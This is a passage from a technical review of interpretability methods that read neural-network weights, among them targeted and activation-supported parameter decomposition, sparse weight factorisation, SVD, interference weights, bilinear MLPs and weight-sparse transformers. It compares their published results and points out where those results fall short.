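The term in brackets is a catch-all for everything that isn't needed on the target inputs. On those inputs, a search picks the most damaging values for $m_\Delta$ and the other masks, so the subcomponents must reproduce the output without relying on the catch-all. On ordinary text, $m_\Delta$ stays at 1. The importance penalty covers both kinds of text but not the catch-all, so training can lower the penalty by moving mechanisms used only on ordinary text into the catch-all.

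On the 50-neuron network with 100 inputs described earlier, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose three inputs as the target and recovered exactly the three matching pieces of the input matrix. This took about 500 training steps instead of 2,500, and five subcomponents per matrix were enough, compared with at least 100 for the full decomposition.

They then returned to VPD's four-layer language model and targeted CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. They estimated that this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. It produced 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On English and other programming languages, the divergence was at least 2, and the model mostly repeated one word. Some subcomponents had narrow roles, such as predicting "px" or "%" after a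 number. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

The most convincing result comes from a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its token vectors, about the size of GPT-2 small. The decomposition targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one line stopped the model from predicting its completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the decomposition without ordinary text, removing the resulting subcomponents did widespread damage.

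They also swapped the writing directions of a "numpy" subcomponent and a "pandas" one but kept the reading directions unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". They tried only two pairs, both picked in advance, and the swap worked for both. The swap is a better test than the emoticon edit because each writing direction still produced its own abbreviation when paired with the other subcomponent's reading direction.

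The narrow target also limits what we can conclude from the subcomponents. On the four-layer model, the two import lines use 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition but 77 in the targeted one. The 77 isn't a count of the model's mechanisms, because the method can merge two mechanisms in the same matrix if they are always active together on the target data.

The method can also miss redundant mechanisms. If two mechanisms each suffice for a prediction, the importance penalty favours keeping one and leaving the other in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number through either of two attention layers, and their method missed many of the redundant parts. They found preliminary signs of the same omission in the CSS decomposition, though not in the 12-layer model. Anyone using the method to erase a fact could therefore leave a second copy in the model.

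### Two sparse matrices in place of one

Sparse weight decomposition, which Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, needs no helper network and no importances. It approximates a matrix by the product of two others that consist mostly of zeros. If the input $h$ is a row of numbers, the method solves

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb E\,\|hW-hAB\|_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|A\|_0+\|B\|_0\le K$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts non-zero entries. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from some coordinates and writes to others. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. Yan and colleagues split it into 768 units and, in their main setting, allowed half as many non-zero entries as the original matrix has weights. An average unit then has 1,536 connections, whereas a dense rank-one piece has 3,840.

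This kind of sparsity differs from VPD's because every unit runs on every input, and the method limits the number of connections instead. With only 768 units, it also can't give each mechanism its own unit when more than 768 mechanisms are in superposition.

For GPT-2, the fit used 16,384 tokens, while transcoders needed about 2 million to reach a similar loss. For one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, it used 2,048 tokens, compared with 67 million or more for transcoders. A variant fits the weights without using any text, but the model then predicts somewhat less well when $K$ is small.

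To extract a circuit, Yan and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task and kept the top ones, setting the rest to their average values. They also tested removing only the top units. The tasks included choosing a later year, a gendered pronoun and the right name in a sentence. In GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, sparse units generally needed far fewer connections than transcoder features to reach the same scores. In one test on GPT-2, keeping the full preference for later years took 12,303 connections with sparse units and 184,320 with a transcoder.

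That comparison overstates the advantage of the sparse units. Each feature of this transcoder has 3,840 connections, so 184,320 connections are only 48 features. The comparison also used a more heavily pruned version of the sparse units, which raised the model's loss by 0.008, compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder. In most of the GPT-2 comparisons, the sparse method did need fewer units as well as fewer connections. But all of these transcoders replaced a single matrix, which is not how transcoders are usually used. When both methods replaced a whole MLP, the results were mixed, and the transcoder was often competitive in the number of units and in how well the kept units performed alone.

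Keeping only a few units in one matrix is an easy test to pass when the rest of the model runs normally. With the variant that uses no text, keeping three units preserved 96% of GPT-2's score on completing a function's documentation, but this may mean only that the matrix contributes little to the task.

When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 at once, the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the non-zero entries lowered it to 3.44, but this trained the model to predict the next token rather than to match GPT-2, so the result is partly a new model. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units aren't unique and can depend on the sample of text, the starting point and the number of connections allowed. They tested only one matrix at the scale of 27 billion parameters.

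### A gate between reading and writing

Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which *Weights Read and Write Features* introduced in September 2026, uses a dictionary of features to decide when each piece of a matrix is in use. It approximates the matrix's output $Wx$ by

$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c,\qquad g_c=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }a_c(r)>0\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

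Here $a_c(r)$ is the activation of feature $c$ in a dictionary for the residual stream $r$. Each subcomponent reads along $v_c$, passes the result through a gate that its feature opens or closes, and writes along $u_c$. For example, if a feature for French text is active and $v_c\cdot x$ is $-1.5$, the gate is open and the subcomponent writes $-1.5\,u_c$. The feature determines only whether the subcomponent contributes, and the amount, which can be negative, depends on the separate reading direction $v_c$.

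Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\|Wx-\hat y\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|r-\hat r\|_2^2\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the stream. The first term is the local signal. The second keeps the gates tied to features that describe the stream. An activation rule holds the average number of open gates at 32 per token, so no sparsity penalty is necessary.

A more direct approach would remove every feature in turn and measure the effect on every subcomponent. With 36,864 of each, there are about 1.4 billion pairs to measure. ASPD instead assigns one feature to each subcomponent from the start, so the pairing is a design choice rather than a finding.

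### When a transcoder is a parameter decomposition

Suppose the gate and the subcomponent use the same direction $e_c$ and the same input $x$. Ignoring offsets, the gate is open when $e_c\cdot x$ is positive, so

$$g_c\,(e_c\cdot x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_c\cdot x)$$

This is a transcoder feature with decoder vector $u_c$. The dictionary's reconstruction loss is no longer needed. *Weights Read and Write Features* concludes that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition.

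The algebra is right, but it depends on a loose definition of decomposition, because ASPD doesn't require its pieces to add up to the weights. In the earlier example of five directions $w_c$ arranged as a pentagon, five gated pieces $w_cw_c^\top$ can each reproduce their own direction perfectly, as long as only the right gate opens. But the pieces add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix they are supposed to decompose. The equivalence also holds only for a transcoder fitted to a single matrix. An ordinary transcoder approximates two matrices with a nonlinearity between them, so its features aren't pieces of either one.

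Activation methods and weight methods therefore differ in whether the pieces must add up to the model's weights and whether the model must keep working when unused pieces are partly removed, rather than in the form of the pieces. In both respects, ASPD is closer to a transcoder than to VPD, although it applies to attention matrices as well as MLPs.

### Three matrices in three models

The researchers compared ASPD with a transcoder of this kind and with VPD on an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They trained each method on two billion tokens. The table gives scores for intruder detection, where guessing would score 0.20.

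| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with a local signal | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

VPD did no better than guessing on Gemma, and its subcomponents there were often active on the same tokens. But the researchers trained the VPD baseline themselves, with the same loss weights for all three models, and found that its sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong. Adjusting the penalty automatically during training didn't help. Ignoring importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, raised VPD's score on GPT-2 to 0.53 but left it at 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't work on larger models with roughly its published settings, though better settings might help.

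The scores also don't support the idea that a weak signal from the output is VPD's main problem. About the same number of layers follow the GPT-2 matrix in layer 0 and the Gemma matrix in layer 13, yet VPD did much worse on Gemma. A local signal raised VPD's scores only slightly, and the transcoder, which also learns from a local signal, scored just 0.29 on Gemma. ASPD's advantage on Gemma more likely comes from gates that read the residual stream. The researchers suggest that activations inside an MLP carry too little information to produce varied components.

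They then tested edits to the model's actual weights. They chose a feature of a separately trained SAE, subtracted the subcomponents with the largest estimated effect on it, and measured what share of the total change in SAE features fell on the chosen one. On Qwen, this share was 6.7 times as large with ASPD's subcomponents as with random ones, and 11.1 times as large when they targeted several features at once. VPD's edits were no better than random ones.

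These multiples exaggerate ASPD's lead over the transcoder, whose multiple for a single feature on Qwen was 2.5. The shares themselves were 5.3% for ASPD and 5.0% for the transcoder. The multiples differ mainly because random edits were less precise with ASPD. On Gemma, the transcoder had the higher multiple, 4.3 compared with 2.7. In every case, roughly 95% or more of the change fell on untargeted features.

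### The requirement that ASPD drops

ASPD doesn't use masks like VPD's, so its training doesn't require the model to work when unused pieces are removed in any combination. Adding random masks to the transcoder lowered its intruder score from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. Leaving the masks out of VPD lowered its score on GPT-2 but raised it slightly on the larger models. The researchers therefore left the requirement out of ASPD, though they still consider it valuable and think it could make edits more precise.

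ASPD thus scales to larger models partly by dropping the strictest test of faithfulness in this line of work. This affects editing, because the real weights have no gates. In the pentagon example, subtracting $w_1w_1^\top$ from the identity matrix removes $w_1$, but it also shifts each neighbouring direction by about 31% of its length. The study doesn't report how well the models predict text when ASPD's pieces replace a matrix, so ASPD's faithfulness is hard to compare with VPD's.

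### The indirect-object circuit

For a case study, the researchers decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 subcomponents. They gave the model the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it completes with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads that do this. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others then steer later heads away from "John", so those heads copy "Mary".

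ASPD adds detail to parts of this account. In the head that detects repetition by continuing earlier patterns, a query subcomponent for names matches a key subcomponent for tokens that follow a name. Removing this pair from the weights eliminated the head's usual attention pattern. The outputs of this head and another that detects duplicates feed subcomponents of a layer-8 head. These subcomponents respond more strongly to a name's second occurrence. Removing the layer-8 head's query subcomponent for prepositions and key subcomponent for repeated names greatly reduced its attention to the second "John".

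These edits show that the subcomponents help control where the heads attend. The researchers didn't report whether the edits changed the model's answer. They also started from the known map of heads, so the study doesn't show that ASPD could have found the circuit on its own.

The account is also too general in places. In the head that copies the name, they found subcomponents that promote female names and suppress male ones, but none specific to Mary. These could explain how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not between Mary and Anna. They also found many subcomponents for a token that follows a name, only a few of which mattered, and suggest feature splitting as one possible cause.

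## Reading weights directly, in ordinary and specially trained models

Parameter decomposition needs many ablations to decide how to divide a weight matrix. Other researchers have tried to read weights without these ablations, either by applying standard linear algebra to ordinary models or by training models whose weights are easier to read.

### Singular vectors and the tokens they promote

A language model ends by multiplying the residual stream by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Multiplying any direction in the stream by the same matrix gives a list of the tokens that direction promotes. Early studies did this for the directions that individual MLP neurons write to the stream, but many of the lists mixed unrelated tokens.

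In 2022, researchers at the AI company Conjecture tried singular vectors instead. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as

$$M=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top$$

Each term reads the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along $u_i$. The reading directions are mutually perpendicular, and so are the writing directions. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the researchers judged 70–80% of the 50 strongest directions to be interpretable. Deleting a direction from the weights mainly changed the scores of related tokens.

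These terms have the same rank-one form as VPD's subcomponents, but SVD keeps the directions perpendicular whether or not the model does. Suppose a matrix copies two features whose directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5:

$$M=w_1w_1^\top+w_2w_2^\top$$

Its singular vectors point along $w_1+w_2$ and $w_1-w_2$, with singular values of 1.5 and 0.5, and neither is one of the features. If the features were perpendicular, both singular values would be 1, and any perpendicular pair in the same plane would be equally valid singular vectors. One reader of the Conjecture work noticed that many singular values in its main example were nearly equal, so the individual directions may be largely arbitrary.

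A large singular value also doesn't prove that a direction matters, because the model's activations may rarely contain it. *Small Singular Values Matter* (NeurIPS 2025) compared the singular values of trained transformers with those expected from random matrices. The smallest values, like the largest, showed signs of learning, and their directions overlapped with major directions in the activations. Reading only the directions with the largest singular values could therefore miss much of what a matrix has learned.

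SVD is still popular because it takes little compute. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) uses singular directions to separate computations inside a single attention head or MLP. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) proposes SVD as a training-free alternative to SAEs and cross-layer transcoders. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applied SVD to the output-value circuits of CLIP and found that the strongest terms in many heads read and write directions with similar meanings. Several related models also had heads devoted to colours, materials or locations.

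*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposes the output matrices of three language models into directions that each promote certain tokens. Miyashita found a known "glitch token" (a token that makes a model behave erratically) in the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, without running the model. The method is useful for checking a vocabulary, but a coherent list of tokens shows only what a direction promotes, not when the model uses that direction or whether it is a single mechanism.

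### Interference between features

The virtual weights between transcoder features avoid that problem because dictionary features don't have to be perpendicular. These weights could form a single wiring diagram that applies to every input, but superposition fills it with accidental connections, called interference weights.

Suppose three source features write to a two-dimensional stream along $(1,0)$, $(0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,0.87)$, and three target features read along the same directions. Each source is meant to activate only its own target. The virtual weights, which are the dot products of the writing and reading directions, are approximately

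$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&-0.5\\0.5&1&0.5\\-0.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The three weights on the diagonal are intended, and the other six are interference. If targets respond only to inputs above 0.5, the network works whenever one source is active at full strength. But if the first and third sources are active together, the second target receives 1 and the other two receive 0.5, so only the wrong target responds. If those two sources never occur together in the data, training does not penalize this error.

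Interference can also be stronger than a real connection. If the third source writes at 0.4 times the strength, its intended weight is 0.4, less than the accidental weight of 0.5 from the first source to the second target.

One way to reduce interference is to study only features active in the same narrow setting. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. Features for a single number connected to features for a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and these connected to features for sums ending in 5. Unlike the edges of an attribution graph, these weights are the same for every sum.

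The result shows that some global weights are readable, but the researchers had to choose the subject first. The weights also cover only direct paths along the stream and leave out attention, which has to bring information about both numbers to the same token before a combination feature can respond.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) looked for a more general way to separate real weights from interference. They trained two toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The real weights matched across the two models, but the interference didn't. In a more complicated toy model, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Removing each weight and measuring the change in loss would work better, but a large model has far too many virtual weights to test each one.

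In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token "IN" should lead to "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" instead promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, although other paths usually outweigh it.

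Turner and colleagues estimated how much each virtual weight affects the output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, far less than removing the smallest 70% did. But this still left about 99 million weights, more than 30 times as many as in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half the weights improved predictions on average, so better detection of interference wouldn't be enough to produce a short description.

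Reading weights one at a time can also mislead. One feature was active on newlines, yet its largest positive weights came from token positions. Input through attention almost cancelled their effect, so position had little influence on when the feature was active. Turner and colleagues suspect that a much shorter description would need different features. They also expect similar interference between the components found by parameter decomposition, because those components communicate through the same residual stream.

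### Bilinear MLPs

Some researchers have changed the model instead, to remove the nonlinearity that makes an MLP's weights hard to read. Like the gated MLPs in Llama, a bilinear MLP multiplies two readings of the stream, but neither passes through a nonlinear function first:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big)$$

Let $w_k$ and $v_k$ be the two reading directions of neuron $k$. For any output direction $u$, let $p_k$ be the amount that the neuron writes along it. Then

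$$u\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_k p_k\,(w_k\cdot x)(v_k\cdot x)=x^\top Qx,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\sum_kp_k\big(w_kv_k^\top+v_kw_k^\top\big)$$

The matrix $Q$ has one entry for each pair of inputs. Stacking the matrices for all output coordinates gives a third-order tensor, an array of numbers with three indices, which describes the layer exactly on every input. Because $Q$ is symmetric, it also has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and

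$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2$$

In the earlier example, a layer had to detect text that is both French ($x$) and legal ($y$). A bilinear neuron can do this by computing $xy$. Its two eigenvalues are ½ and −½, which gives

$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

If only one input is 1, the terms cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mechanism in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One feature promotes words such as "good" after a negation like "not", when the preceding text would otherwise suggest a negative word. The matrix for this feature had two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Features for negative words activated both eigenvectors about equally, so the two eigenvector terms, which have opposite signs,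 cancelled unless a negation feature was also active. These two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation.

Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clear. But in three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most output features with a correlation above 0.75 on the inputs that activated those features. The researchers also used only the weights of a small image classifier to recover the rule it had learned. The classifier labelled images by their similarity to one particular handwritten "1" or to the negative of that image, and the main eigenvector showed this "1".

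The method shares some of SVD's limits, since the eigenvectors must be perpendicular and may mix several meanings. In deep models, the useful output directions come from SAEs, so the analysis again depends on text. The method also covers only one layer at a time, and two bilinear layers in a row already compute a degree-four polynomial.

Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear models reached the same loss as standard gated ones when trained for the same time, and a slightly worse loss when trained on the same amount of data. But as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes, deployed language models still use gated layers with the nonlinearity, so a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch.

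### Training with mostly zero weights

A more radical approach is to remove most of the connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this to transformers they trained at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The number they kept fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many of them. Yan and colleagues, by contrast, approximate the matrices of an existing model with sparse ones.

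Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible completions. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15 when all other nodes were fixed at their average values. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted Python code about equally well overall.

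In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to predict the closing mark.

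Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens. The average for two open brackets falls from 0.2 over 10 tokens to 0.02 over 100, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The full model did so, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors in the sparse model, as predicted. These tests are stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because they use the circuit to predict errors on new inputs.

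A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, partly because current processors are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero simplifies the circuits but worsens the predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improves both. But Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

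### Small circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on three tasks in simple English. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the circuit search could also find circuits for behaviour the model didn't have. For example, in a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting the right pronoun.

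Some circuits also worked differently from the full model. In one, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token. It still worked because the only information left for it to copy came from names.

In another task, each prompt had two names, and the pronoun should match the gender of the first. The names always had opposite genders during the circuit search, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that almost always failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was correct about 81% of the time.

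Drori blames the circuit search rather than sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition suspected that effects that cancelled each other out were hiding important parts of the circuits, and recommended partial removals, either random or worst-case, as in VPD.

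### Describing one weight at a time

A sparse model's weights might also be interpretable without a search for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this on individual MLP weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026). They set one non-zero weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions that use only the nearby tokens to describe when the weight matters.

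To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only at the tokens where the function applied. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it at those tokens reduces the rise to 0.0001, the function accounts for 90% of the effect. They also tried restoring the weight only at the other tokens, which should recover almost nothing. To pass, a function had to apply to no more than half of all tokens and account for at least 75% of the effect, while restoring the weight at the other tokens could recover at most 25%.

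The abstract reports that 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models are interpretable, but this range doesn't match the results of any of the three main tests. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed each test. The last test required a reliably high average over ten more text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
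| OpenAI sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Under the strictest test, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights was about six times the other model's. The shares varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

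Some of the gap comes from the size of the effects. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, so the scores vary more between text samples. The sparse models had many more weights with large effects, and roughly a quarter of those passed the strictest test.

One weight in the OpenAI model mattered only at the words "import" and "from". In a neuron that responds to numbers, different input weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits. These descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also can't easily express a condition such as being inside an unfinished string, so some of the weights that failed may still have a clear role.

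### What readable models are good for

One objection is that studying a model built to be readable may reveal little about the models people use. Gao and colleagues accept that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls interpretable pretraining a downside of the approach and says the main advantage is that the approach guarantees sparse connections without interference.

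Their main reply is that sparse models can supply test cases. They propose building a series of them up to the ability of GPT-3, in the hope that sparse and dense models share types of circuit. The evidence that they do is limited. Both kinds of model find the same tokens hard to predict, but those tokens could be hard for any model. The bracket errors are better evidence, though different mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

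They also tried to link sparse and dense models directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP block, "bridges" translated each model's activations into the other's. They also trained hybrids, in which one model computed the early layers and the other computed the rest, to match the dense model's output.

In a pair of four-layer models, one sparse and one dense, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the bridges can find directions that affect the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes them the way the sparse model does. Each bridge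 is a kind of SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations, so the approach again depends on a learned dictionary.

Sparse models could be more immediately useful for testing other interpretability methods. Their circuits combine several inputs and are learned by training to predict Python code, unlike those in most of the toy networks used to test parameter decomposition. But researchers would first need to confirm the circuits with stricter ablations. Sparse models also contain less superposition than ordinary ones, so a method designed to handle superposition could succeed on them and still fail on ordinary models.
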